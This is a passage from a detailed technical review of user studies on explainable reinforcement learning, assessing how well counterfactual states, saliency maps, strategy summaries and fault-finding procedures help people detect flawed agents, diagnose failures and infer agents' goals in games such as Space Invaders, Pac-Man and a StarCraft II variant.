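Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) make this point in *GANterfactual-RL*, and their automatic tests support it. Their team included Matthew Olson, who led the Space Invaders study. They used his program to generate altered frames, each meant to make the agent choose a particular action, and fed these back to the same two agents. The normal agent chose the intended action only 18% of the time, and the flawed one 17%. Picking at random among the game's six actions would give about 17%.

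The agents normally receive four successive frames, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of one frame, which may have affected their choice of action. But under the same conditions, the team's own program produced the intended action 70% of the time for the normal agent and 53% for the flawed one. So for most of the pictures in the 2021 study, the agent probably would not have done what the label described. Nine out of ten people still found the flawed agent, because the pictures correctly showed which object had no effect on its actions.

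An agent that can see its ship but tends to steer it towards the bullets would be a harder test. The ship would move in this agent's counterfactual states, as it does in a normal agent's, so participants would have to notice *how* it moves. For that, they would need pictures that correctly showed what the agent would do, and the pictures did so less than a fifth of the time.

The researchers also set the program's λ to 100 for the flawed agent, instead of the usual 50, so that the changes would be easy to see. This probably made the aliens, bullets and barriers change more, while the ship stayed where it was. The adjustment was fair, because an inspector could raise λ for any agent whose altered frames look almost identical to the originals. But it means that participants compared two agents whose pictures were made with different settings.

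The nearest-neighbour examples are particularly bad at revealing this flaw. The program looks for frames that are similar from the agent's point of view, and the flawed agent can't see its ship, so the matching frame can show the ship almost anywhere. In the published examples, its position does often change. The blue highlights then mark the ship as a change, which suggests that it matters to the agent. The generated states easily outperform these examples, but a saliency map would have been a better comparison, because it should show nothing at the ship's position for the flawed agent.

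Huber and colleagues found that their own program also keeps the ship in place for the flawed agent and moves it for the normal one. They expect it to be about as useful for finding the flaw, but they didn't repeat the experiment with people. Repeating it would be worthwhile, since the agents already exist and the new pictures are more often true.

### When nobody says that an agent is defective

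The task is easier than real inspection because participants know that exactly one of the agents is defective. Someone who can't tell whether either agent is acceptable can still get a perfect score by picking the one that behaves more strangely. An inspector usually has a single agent, which may be sound, and can wrongly judge it defective. This test doesn't measure that kind of mistake.

These false alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are defective, and an inspector catches 90% of the defective ones but wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones (all invented numbers). The inspector rejects 45 defective agents and 190 sound ones, so fewer than one in five of the rejected agents is defective. The 90% is similar to what people achieved with the generated states, but neither experiment provides a figure for how often people wrongly reject sound agents.

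Work by Atrey and colleagues suggests that false alarms could be common with saliency maps, because it's easy to make up a story about them. Researchers could measure this by giving some participants two sound agents and letting them answer "neither". They could also drop the list of possible flaws. Olson and colleagues offered four, so a participant who had never considered that an agent might fail to see the ship would find that idea on the list.

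The 60 Space Invaders participants all judged the same pair of agents, using the same ten screenshots of each. More participants would make the result for those screenshots more precise, but wouldn't show whether it extends to other flaws. To test that, researchers would have to plant many different flaws, preferably including some that don't involve a visible object. Huber and colleagues think that changing an agent's rewards is a more natural way to produce different agents than hiding part of the screen, and that it forces people to analyse strategies instead of looking for ignored objects.

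Studies can avoid telling participants that an agent is defective by asking them what each agent can and can't do. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether short selections of an agent's play helped 82 people recruited online understand different agents' capabilities and limitations. A selection might contain the agent's most certain moments, its least certain ones, or a mixture.

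### Ranking six agents

Using more agents also makes the task harder. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, asked ten people to rank six agents from best to worst. The agents played a larger version of noughts and crosses, on a board of nine by four squares, in which four in a row wins.

The researchers trained one agent until it beat a random player 98.2% of the time. They made weaker versions, which they call mutants, by copying its neural network and adding random noise to the weights in one layer. They produced 24 mutants by varying the layer and the amount of noise, and chose five spread fairly evenly in strength. They had every agent play 1,000 games against each of the others to establish the true order of strength.

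Participants watched games between agents of their choice and looked at charts of how each agent had scored the squares on the board. A square's score is the predicted chance of winning minus the predicted chance of losing. After every game, participants wrote down what had happened and why, using a questionnaire adapted from a US Army procedure for reviewing exercises.

| Agent | Wins out of 5,000 | People who ranked it correctly, out of 10 |
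|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,470 | 7 |
| Mutant, 2nd | 3,811 | 5 |
| Mutant, 3rd | 2,712 | 3 |
| Mutant, 4th | 2,017 | 3 |
| Mutant, 5th | 1,474 | 4 |
| Mutant, 6th | 503 | 7 |

Of the 60 placements, 29 were exactly right, compared with about ten expected from random ordering. Two people got the whole order right, which someone guessing would have a one in 720 chance of doing. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were off by one rank.

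People did best with the top and bottom agents and worst with the middle ones, partly because an agent at either end of the list can be misplaced in only one direction. The middle agents were also very closely matched. The third-placed agent beat the fourth in only 526 of their 1,000 games, so a participant who watched a handful would have little chance of seeing which was better. Even the true order depends on how performance is measured. Against a random player, the fifth-placed agent won 81.4% of its games and the fourth-placed one won 73.0%.

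Dodge and colleagues propose using such rankings to measure an explanation's *resolution*, a term they borrow from microscopes. An explanation with high resolution lets people tell apart two nearly equal agents. Researchers could add less and less noise until people can no longer see a difference, then report the smallest difference an explanation reveals. This would be more informative than a score for one pair of agents.

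The experiment doesn't measure this yet. All ten participants had the charts, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The noise also makes the mutants play worse, so people can get much of the order right just by watching who wins. This wouldn't work for the Breakout agent that used the hints or the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its ship, because both scored well.

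## Finding the cause of a failure in a single agent

Someone who investigates a crash usually has just one agent and a record of what it did, and has to work out why the crash happened or what would have prevented it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, borrow two terms from software engineering. A *failure* is a bad decision that the user can see, and a *fault* is the mistaken reasoning behind it.

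Finding the fault in a single agent is harder than picking the flawed one of two, partly because people can't compare the agent with a second one, as they could in the Space Invaders experiment. They have to already know how an agent without the fault would behave.

The cause of a failure can also lie several steps before it. If a driving agent has five possible actions at each step, it could have taken 3,124 other sequences of actions (5⁵ − 1) in the last five steps before a crash. Several of these may avoid the crash, so there can be more than one correct diagnosis. For example, if the car could have avoided the crash by either braking or changing lanes, "it didn't brake" and "it stayed in its lane" are both reasonable diagnoses.

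Researchers make diagnosis manageable by offering a short list of possible causes or by choosing failures with only one remedy. People did quite well in one of the experiments below, but none of the experiments directly compares diagnosis with choosing between two agents.

### Crashes on a simulated motorway

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, trained an agent to drive on a motorway, where it could speed up, slow down, change lanes to the left or right, or carry on as before. It hit another car in 247 of 1,000 runs. For each crash, their program looks for a different sequence of actions that would have prevented it:

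1. It takes the last five actions before the crash and makes 50 altered copies of the sequence.
2. It replays each copy in the simulator, with the other cars behaving exactly as before, and rejects any that still ends in a crash.
3. It scores the rest on how few actions they change, how recent the changes are, and how often they avoid a crash when the other cars behave differently.
4. It combines and alters the sequences to make new ones, and repeats the process for five rounds.

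The score for recency is

R = Σ i × cᵢ × 2 / (k(k + 1))

where k is 5, and cᵢ is 1 if the action i steps before the crash has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Lower is better. Changing the last action before the crash costs 1/15, and changing the one five steps earlier costs 1/3. (The published formula omits the factor i, but the published scores are only possible with it.)

The program keeps every sequence that no other sequence beats overall, because some users might prefer braking and others changing lanes. It found at least one remedy for 89% of the crashes.

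Sixty people recruited online studied ten crashes with explanations. The explanations showed both groups which earlier action to change, and showed one group what the agent should have done instead. Both groups then had to find the action to change in new crashes without explanations, and say how to prevent each crash. The test had nine usable crashes.

| | Saw the faulty action and a better one | Saw only the faulty action |
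|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people in each group, these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 for finding the action, and 46 and 50 for correcting the failure.

The groups were equally good at finding the action at fault, which isn't surprising because both were given the same information about it. The researchers made the shorter explanations by removing the better action from the longer ones. When correcting the failures, the group that saw the better actions got four fewer answers right, although seeing them should have helped.

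Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task was too complex. Earlier studies of counterfactual states showed people one state at a time, while this one required them to connect a sequence of states and actions to the outcome. They speculate that counterfactual explanations may not be enough for non-experts in such a complicated setting, and hope to test experts.

This is plausible, but the study's design could also explain the result. Each explanation described how to avoid one particular crash, and people had to work out for themselves what the ten examples had in common. The researchers also tested people only on crashes with a single remedy, although their program found more than two remedies per crash on average. The test crashes were probably harder than usual as a result, and people had no use for the variety of remedies the program is designed to provide.

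Like the researchers' RACCER experiment, this one had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped. Comparing the results with chance would give some indication, but the paper doesn't state how many options people had. If they chose from the last five actions, random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

### Showing what the agent expected

Explanations made a much bigger difference in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, where people could look at them while diagnosing the failure. The agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers added a *reverse world model*, which predicts a state from the one that followed it. They trained it on the same recordings as the world model, but in reverse order, pairing each picture with the action that had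 led to it.

As an invented example, suppose a robot usually collects milk from a cow beside the stove. Somebody moves the cow, and the robot wanders off without any milk. The user asks why it didn't collect the milk, and the program produces an explanation like this:

1. The world model predicts the state that would follow if the robot collected the milk.
2. The reverse world model starts from that state and predicts what came before it.
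3. The program turns this prediction into a picture, which shows the cow beside the stove.

The user can compare the picture with the real kitchen and see that the cow is in the wrong place. The procedure doesn't test whether the agent would collect the milk in the pictured state. It relies on the reverse model having learned what usually came before that action in training.

Seventy people took part online, 33 without explanations and 37 with them. In each of four videos, they watched a robot fail to make coffee properly because the researchers had changed something in its surroundings. The researchers had trained the agents in surroundings that never changed so that the agents would cope badly with any change. The recipes were fictional and could include lava, so knowing how to make coffee was little help.

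Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it, including one from the moment the robot first went wrong. Beside each snapshot, the explanation group also saw a picture of what the agent expected. People diagnosed the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers had changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
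|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it did need | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to an object it did need | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it did need | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The overall test treats all 280 answers as independent, although each person gave four. But the difference is also significant in each scenario separately, where each person gave only one answer. The published p-values are one-sided. For the removal of the unneeded object, the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is still strong evidence. People took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario with the explanations and 3.68 without them, so the explanations didn't slow them down.

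However, the pictures nearly gave away the answer. The explanation group could compare the surroundings the agent expected with the real ones, while the other group saw only the altered surroundings in its video and snapshots. An ordinary picture of the kitchen before the change might have worked just as well. Adding a third group with such a picture would show whether the reverse world model adds anything.

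The causes in this study were also changes to the agent's surroundings. That suits the researchers' aim of helping people who can't retrain a robot but can change its surroundings, for example by putting the cow back. The study doesn't show that people could use these pictures to find an error in the agent itself, such as an inability to see part of the screen.

Even with explanations, only about a quarter of people found the missing object that the recipe didn't need. They probably had little reason to suspect it, since its absence would affect only an agent that relied on its surroundings looking exactly the same every time.

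### Letting people ask for evidence

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let people search a library of recorded clips to test their own ideas about an agent. In the motorway version, a user fills in menus describing how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. Someone might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, is no longer behind one at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The program translates this into a logical formula:

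(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "eventually" and G means "always from then on". The program searches the recordings for stretches that fit the formula.

The search tool partly makes up for the lack of a second agent, because a user who suspects that the agent drives badly behind other cars can compare clips of it behind a car with clips of it on an open road. Amitai and colleagues gave a debugging task to people with some knowledge of AI, and report that participants performed better with the search tool than with a fixed strategy summary. The researchers also saw participants propose explanations for the agent's behaviour and then confirm or reject them.

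The motorway menus allow 30,000 queries, but an expert has to choose in advance what the menus describe. If the colour of the car in front triggers the failure and no menu covers colour, people can't search for it directly.

### Faults in an agent that plans ahead

A network outputs the driving agent's choices directly, so there are no intermediate steps to read. An agent that plans ahead makes predictions as it chooses an action, and people can check those predictions for mistakes. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tried this with the planning agent that the Oregon State researchers built after the tank experiment.

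The agent plays Tug of War, a game made with StarCraft II. Each player has one base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane, and buys buildings that produce soldiers. A player can win by destroying either of the opponent's bases. Before each decision, the agent selects its 20 most promising actions and 10 likely replies to each, and a network predicts the state that would follow each pair. The agent then repeats this from every predicted state with 5 actions and 3 replies to each, which gives 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 possible futures. Another network estimates the chance of winning from each future, and the agent picks the action with the best estimate against the opponent's strongest replies.

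Three of the system's software developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours looking for errors in 13 games the agent had lost. They focused on decisions just before a sudden fall in the predicted chance of winning, and on decisions where that chance varied widely between actions. They found that the agent sometimes predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the rules don't allow. It also predicted enemy soldiers that no building could have produced, and kept planning after its own base was gone. In one case, two almost identical futures led to very different forecasts of which enemy base the agent would destroy.

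The team then wrote a script to search for predictions of recovering bases. In 4 of 6 lost games, the agent made this mistake shortly before losing. The search covered only lost games, so it doesn't show whether the mistake was less common in games the agent won.

The case study had no control group, and its participants had built the system themselves. Lam and colleagues chose them because experts are likely to be the first users of such a tool. The researchers compare searching the tree without guidance to looking for a needle in a haystack.

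### Does a fixed procedure help?

Khanna and colleagues tested whether a step-by-step procedure would help outsiders search the same agent's reasoning for faults. They adapted it from the US Army's after-action review and called it After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. Then, for each decision, participants say what happened, why, and what they would change.

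The 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken an AI course. The researchers flipped a coin to decide who would use the procedure. Everyone saw the same replay of a lost game and the same part of the agent's planning tree at two decision points, which together contained ten known bugs. People who used the procedure had to answer its questions about every problem they reported and finish one row of the tree before starting another. They could also label the problems. The other group only had to mark each problem, describe it and say how serious it was, in any order.

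All ten bugs came from the agent, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them after pilot participants had trouble noticing such errors. For example, they changed one prediction to show a base recovering from 20 health points to 100.

A participant could earn one point for marking a bug's location and one for describing it correctly, with half a point for a partly correct description. The researchers calculated two scores:

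recall = points earned / (2 × number of bugs)

precision = points earned / (2 × number of reports)

Recall measures the share of the bugs that a person found, and precision measures the points they earned per report. Finding the same bug again earned no more points.

| Average per person | With the procedure (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
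| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the procedure found the equivalent of 2.3 bugs out of ten, compared with 0.8 for the others, so their average recall was about three times as high. The difference in recall is highly significant (p < 0.0001), and the difference in precision is barely significant (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues write that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

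On average, people with the procedure submitted 6.9 more reports and earned the equivalent of 1.5 more bugs, or about 22% of full credit per extra report. People can find more bugs just by reporting more problems, but these extra reports were at least as good as the rest.

Precision was 17.9%, but the other 82.1% of reports weren't necessarily all false alarms, because repeating a correct report also lowers precision. Someone who correctly reported the same bug four times would have a precision of 25% with no false alarms. Partly correct reports lower the score too. Participants also used about 70 labels such as "no problem" to record that they had checked something and found nothing wrong, and these probably counted as reports. Khanna and colleagues don't give a separate count of false alarms, but there were probably many in both groups, since precision was so low and the instructions were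 "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

The group with the procedure also spent significantly more time at both decision points, so some of its advantage may come from looking for longer. Researchers could test this by making the other group spend the same time on the tree. The experiment also can't show which part of the procedure helped, whether it was the questions, the labels or having to finish each row.

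Participants could find one of these bugs without finding out why the agent lost, because they didn't have to show that the bug changed a decision. The display showed five of the 20 actions the agent had considered: the two best, a middling one and the two worst. A wrong prediction about one of the worst actions is a fault, but it may not have affected what the agent did.

### Failed runs of language-model agents

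Recent studies have set similar tasks with agents built on language models. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), six people summarised the errors in two failed runs. They were given the task, the correct answer and the agents' wrong one. In *AgentStepper* (2026), twelve people had 12 minutes each to find the bug that had made a software-writing agent fail. These agents leave written records, which are easier to follow than a network's choice of lane. But the bug in *AgentStepper* was in the logic of the agent's program, so finding it is little evidence that people could detect a defect acquired in training, like the Space Invaders agent's. It's also hard to mark a diagnosis when nobody knows the cause beforehand. The researchers knew it in the coffee and Tug of War experiments, but *DiLLS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language-model agents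 work together, had no established correct answers. Its researchers instead asked participants to support each failure they identified with evidence.

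## Recognising an agent's strategy or goal

An agent can play well and still pursue a goal that its owner never intended. There is then no failure to investigate, and people have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. Three experiments tested whether explanations help people do this, each with several agents trained on different rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. People did better after watching important moments of play than after watching ordinary ones. Counterfactual states and short videos also helped, but saliency maps mostly didn't.

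### Choosing which moments to show

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested strategy summaries and saliency maps together. They generated the summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm that avoids showing several similar moments.

The original algorithm measures a state's importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. This worked in a simple version of Pac-Man with four actions, but the Atari version has nine, and two of the three agents were clearly biased against some of them. An agent that rarely tries an action has little basis for estimating its value, so the lowest Q-value may be meaningless. The researchers therefore used the second-best action instead of the worst:

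I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

If a ghost is close behind Pac-Man and the Q-values are 60 for going left and 5 for every other action (invented numbers), the importance is 55. In a quiet corridor with Q-values of 40 and 39, the importance is 1.

The new formula has its own weakness. The researchers point out that "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect in this game. If both are worth 60 and every other action is worth 5, the importance is zero, even though seven of the nine actions would be serious mistakes. The algorithm can therefore miss some dangerous moments.

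To make a summary, the program takes a recording of 10,000 of the agent's decisions and does the following:

1. It sorts the states by importance.
2. It goes down the list and skips any state that looks too similar to one already in the summary.
3. It stops at five states and adds the ten states before and after each one, which makes clips of about three seconds.

For comparison, the researchers made summaries from five states picked at random from the same recording. The 2020 preprint of the paper calls these "random" summaries. They mostly show ordinary moments, since those make up most of a game.

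### Important moments against ordinary ones

The experiment had 133 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk and split into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw important moments and two saw ordinary ones. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the video.

Everyone studied the same three agents. The regular agent learned from the game's own points. The power-pill agent got a reward only for eating power pills, which briefly turn the ghosts blue and edible. The ghost-fearing agent learned from the game's points plus a penalty of 100 for being eaten. The researchers hid the score so that people couldn't use it to tell which agent was doing best.

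Participants described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it, out of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They gained one point each for an object connected to the agent's goal and for Pac-Man, because all three agents relied on his position. They lost a point for an object unrelated to the agent's rewards, and half a point for one that affected the rewards but wasn't the agent's focus. Participants then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them, with a small bonus for picking the one that scored more points.

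| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Score for picking objects, all three agents | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Seeing important moments helped people pick the right objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). The tests were one-sided, but both results remain significant if the p-values are doubled. People who saw important moments also named the agents' goals more often in their written descriptions.

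The evidence is weaker for choosing between agents. Without maps, showing important moments raised the share of correct choices from 54%, hardly better than chance, to 70% (p = 0.014). With maps, the difference was six percentage points and not significant (p = 0.18).

### Why the saliency maps added so little

The maps did not significantly improve results on any measure. Object scores were almost the same with and without maps for important moments, but the average score for ordinary moments was half as high with maps as without.

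The paper doesn't discuss this drop, because it tested only whether the maps helped. The p-value for an improvement was 0.965, so a test for harm would give about 0.035 and an ordinary two-sided test about 0.07. Harm therefore isn't established either, but it is better supported than any benefit in this task. One possible reason for the drop is that the maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man. In an ordinary moment this area often contains normal pills, and picking them could lower the score by up to one point.

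The most promising result for the maps was in the written descriptions. With important moments, these scored 2.13 on average with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088, one-sided). Huber and colleagues note that this is similar to the marginal result for saliency maps in the tank experiment. But they report that the improvement came mainly from people noticing that the agent paid attention to Pac-Man's surroundings. The marking scheme gave a point for this observation for each agent, although anyone could make it by looking at where the green was, without learning much about what the agent was trying to do.

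A likely reason for the poor results is that the maps looked too similar for agents with different goals. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the Q-value of one action and works backwards through the network to the pixels, dividing the value among the units that contributed to it. The researchers used a selective version that keeps only the largest contributor in some layers. They found that the power-pill agent, for example, didn't seem to look directly at power pills in a way that people could recognise. Their checks also showed that the maps changed little from one action to another, so they can't explain why the agent went left instead of right.

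People also found the maps hard to interpret. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, when in fact it hadn't yet learned what was important. In the main experiment, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their object choices mentioned the highlighting, even in the groups that had it.

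### Counterfactual states for three Pac-Man agents

In 2023, Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual states, which are altered game frames, could reveal an agent's strategy. For example, Pac-Man might not take the shortest path to a pill, leaving it unclear whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or hasn't recognised the path. If the agent takes the shortest path in an altered frame without the ghost, it was probably avoiding the ghost in the original.

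The team made its pictures with GANterfactual-RL, which treats the problem as translating between categories of image. Each category contains the frames in which the agent takes a particular action, such as going left. One neural network learns to turn a frame from one category into a frame from another while changing as little as possible. A second network checks that the result looks real and belongs to the intended category.

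The researchers compared these pictures with those from Olson's program, which had helped people find the Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its ship. Olson's pictures made the three Pac-Man agents choose the intended action in 20% to 28% of cases, while the new pictures did so in 46% to 59%. Choosing at random among the five possible actions would give 20%.

The agents resembled those in the 2021 experiment, except that the ghost-fearing one now got a small reward for every step it stayed alive. For each agent, participants saw five still frames selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and the action the agent took in each. In two of the three groups, they could also move a slider to turn each frame into a counterfactual state. All participants then chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to the agent. They scored a point only if they chose the object that the agent's rewards emphasised,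 either alone or with Pac-Man. The maximum score was 3, and choosing at random among all permitted answers would score about 0.3.

| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With Olson's counterfactual states | 28 | 1.18 |
| With the new counterfactual states | 23 | 1.65 |

The new pictures roughly doubled the score compared with the frames alone (p = 0.001, one-sided). Their lead over Olson's pictures is less certain, because the published p-value of 0.038 is one-sided and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The group that saw Olson's pictures did somewhat better than the group that saw only the frames, though a two-sided test of that difference would give about 0.09. The researchers had expected Olson's pictures to mislead people and lower their scores.

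Exclusions made the groups slightly less comparable. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the group with the new pictures, two from the group with Olson's and none from the group with frames only. They excluded people who gave nonsensical answers, finished unusually fast or never looked at a counterfactual state, but the last criterion couldn't apply to the group with frames only, who weren't shown any. This may have removed careless participants mainly from the groups with explanations, but it probably doesn't account for the main result. Even if all seven people excluded from the group with the new pictures had scored zero, that group's average would have been 1.27, still well above 0.80.

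### Better understanding, but no better choices

The same participants then saw the agents in pairs and, from each pair, chose one to earn more points and one to survive longer. The three groups didn't differ significantly in these choices, and people who saw the new counterfactual states did no better than people who saw only the frames.

The agents' actual results help explain why:

| Agent | Average score | Average number of steps survived |
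|---|---|---|
| Regular | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | 1,488 | 696 |
| Ghost-fearing | 944 | 6,490 |

The ghost-fearing agent survives about nine times as long as the regular one but earns less than half as many points. Huber and colleagues write that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also score more. That can be wrong in this game, because eating blue ghosts is worth a lot of points and an aggressive agent eats more of them.

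The researchers counted five questions, leaving out whether the regular or the power-pill agent survived longer because their survival times were so close. A participant who correctly recognises the ghost-fearing agent but assumes that survival leads to a high score will get both survival questions right and both questions about that agent's points wrong. They can therefore get at most three of the five right, while someone who tosses a coin for every question will average 2.5. Knowing the agent's strategy barely improves a participant's score in this test unless they also know how the game awards points.

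In the 2021 experiment, people who saw important moments made better choices than people who saw ordinary ones. All three groups in the 2023 experiment saw important moments, so it couldn't repeat that comparison. It instead tested the effect of adding altered pictures, which don't seem to have helped people choose between agents.

### Naming one goal out of four

Picking important objects states a goal only indirectly. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues asked people to name the goal directly. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward function, and showed participants an explanation of one agent's decision at a time.

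In this experiment, published in October 2025, the four goals were:

- **Eat dots.** The agent gets 1 point for each dot, the game's normal pills.
- **Eat power pills and ghosts.** It gets 1 point for each power pill and each blue ghost.
- **Survive.** It gets half a point for every step it stays alive.
- **Lose a life.** It loses half a point for every step it stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

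The researchers included the last goal because no sensible player would pursue it, and they wanted to know whether people could recognise irrational behaviour.

A hundred people, recruited online, answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, in random order. This gave 400 answers for each kind, about 100 per goal. One kind was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. Another showed, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected in each of the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

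| Explanation | Correct overall | Goal people recognised best | Average for the other three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | Eat power pills and ghosts, 69.3% | About 48% |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | Lose a life, 50.5% | About 30% |
| Next action | 28.7% | Survive, 46.5% | About 23% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | Not stated | Not stated |

The abstract reports that only one of the four explanations beat chance for the tested goals. This is true if an explanation has to beat chance for every goal. The video beat chance even for its hardest goal, eating dots, where 40.5% of answers were right.

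Across all four goals, however, people did better than chance with the reward display too. They gave 140 correct answers out of 400, when guessing would produce about 100. If the answers were independent, guessing would produce a result this good less than once in 10,000 tries. But most of the advantage over guessing came from the "lose a life" goal. Without it, people were right about 30% of the time, which is not quite significantly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.06).

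The result for the next action is unclear. Participants gave 115 correct answers, more than the 100 expected, but a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

### Where the answers went wrong

The reward display showed negative expected rewards only for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could identify that agent without understanding anything else about its play.

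Surprisingly, about half of the answers for that agent were still wrong. Consider a participant who knows only that negative rewards mean "lose a life" and positive rewards mean something else. They will always recognise that agent, and they can guess among the remaining three goals for the others. Their expected accuracy is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = 50%

Participants actually scored 35%, so many of them can't have been using even this simple rule. They could in principle have identified the other goals from the chart too, because an agent rewarded for surviving should expect a steady half point per step, while power pills and ghosts bring occasional rewards. Towers and colleagues say this was the most technical of the four explanations and that people needed to know what a reward is to use it. Several participants also said they hadn't understood the explanations or the task, so the low score may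 be due to poor instructions as much as to a poor explanation.

With the videos, people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. For the agent whose goal was to eat normal pills, people named power pills and ghosts 46 times and the correct goal only 41 times. Pac-Man can't reach a power pill without eating some normal pills on the way, so short videos of the two agents can look similar. For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, people named the correct goal 45 times but power pills and ghosts 28 times, presumably because running into a ghost to die looks a lot like chasing one.

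People who saw the sentence about the next action still seem to have relied on their own expectations. They answered "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat power pills and ghosts" 59 times. Accuracy for the survival agent was high partly because people favoured "survive" as an answer. They chose it for 46.5% of that agent's actions, but also for about 32% of the other agents' actions. The gap suggests that the sentence gave people a little information about survival, although it didn't help them recognise the other three goals.

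Saliency maps produced a strange pattern. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong:

| Real goal | Most common answer with saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat power pills and ghosts |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat power pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently mistook one goal for another. They suggest that saliency maps can reveal a goal only if the network relies on the same parts of the screen that people expect to matter for it. This may well be right, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If everyone had guessed, a wrong answer would have been the most common one about three times in four for any given goal, and about a third of the time for all four goals at once. The clearest case is the agent whose goal was to lose a life, for which "eat dots" got 37 answers. Among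 the 16 combinations of real goal and answer, guessing would produce at least one count that high about one time in twelve. The overall accuracy of 22.5% isn't significantly below chance either. The safest reading is that the maps didn't help, and the evidence that they misled people is only suggestive.

### What the 53% can be compared with

All 100 people saw all four kinds of explanation, and the experiment had no group without explanations. The missing group matters less than usual for the comparison with chance, because the researchers paired each of 20 moments from the game with an explanation from all four agents. Each moment therefore belonged equally often to every goal, and somebody who saw it without an explanation could not have done better than 25% on average. The people who watched the videos must have got their information from them.

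It's much harder to say what the method of choosing the videos contributed. People can learn a lot from watching an agent play, without any explanation. The program picks a moment from training that resembles the one in the question, but a random clip of the same agent might have worked equally well. Testing this would require a group that watched ordinary clips of the same length. A group that watched moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would also be useful, since those worked better than ordinary ones in the 2021 experiment.

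The four explanations also contain very different amounts of information. A video shows many actions in a row, while the sentence gives only one. Since one action can serve several goals, even a perfect reasoner may not do much better than 29%. The researchers could estimate this limit by checking how often the four agents choose the same action in the same state, but they don't report doing so.

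Some participants may also have rushed. People who spent more time on the questions tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, and time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. But with 100 participants, a correlation that strong would rarely occur by chance (p ≈ 0.001). The survey tested comprehension before the questions but had no attention checks during them. The researchers say that next time they would add these checks and ask more questions about each explanation.

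A more basic difficulty with the method is that an agent may not have learned the goal its designers rewarded. Huber and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers could not yet establish the true reasoning behind an agent's choices, so they used the reward function as a substitute. Towers and colleagues noticed that their own agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals. A participant who interprets such a move correctly may therefore choose a goal that is marked wrong. Longer training would reduce this problem, as would checking that each agent does better at its own goal than the other three agents do.

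The list of goals makes the task easier than a real inspection, as did the list of possible flaws in the Space Invaders experiment. In the 2021 experiment, people had to describe each agent's strategy in their own words before they picked objects from a list. Describing the strategy this way is closer to what an inspector does, but the researchers then have to decide which descriptions count as correct.

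### Saliency maps in the three experiments

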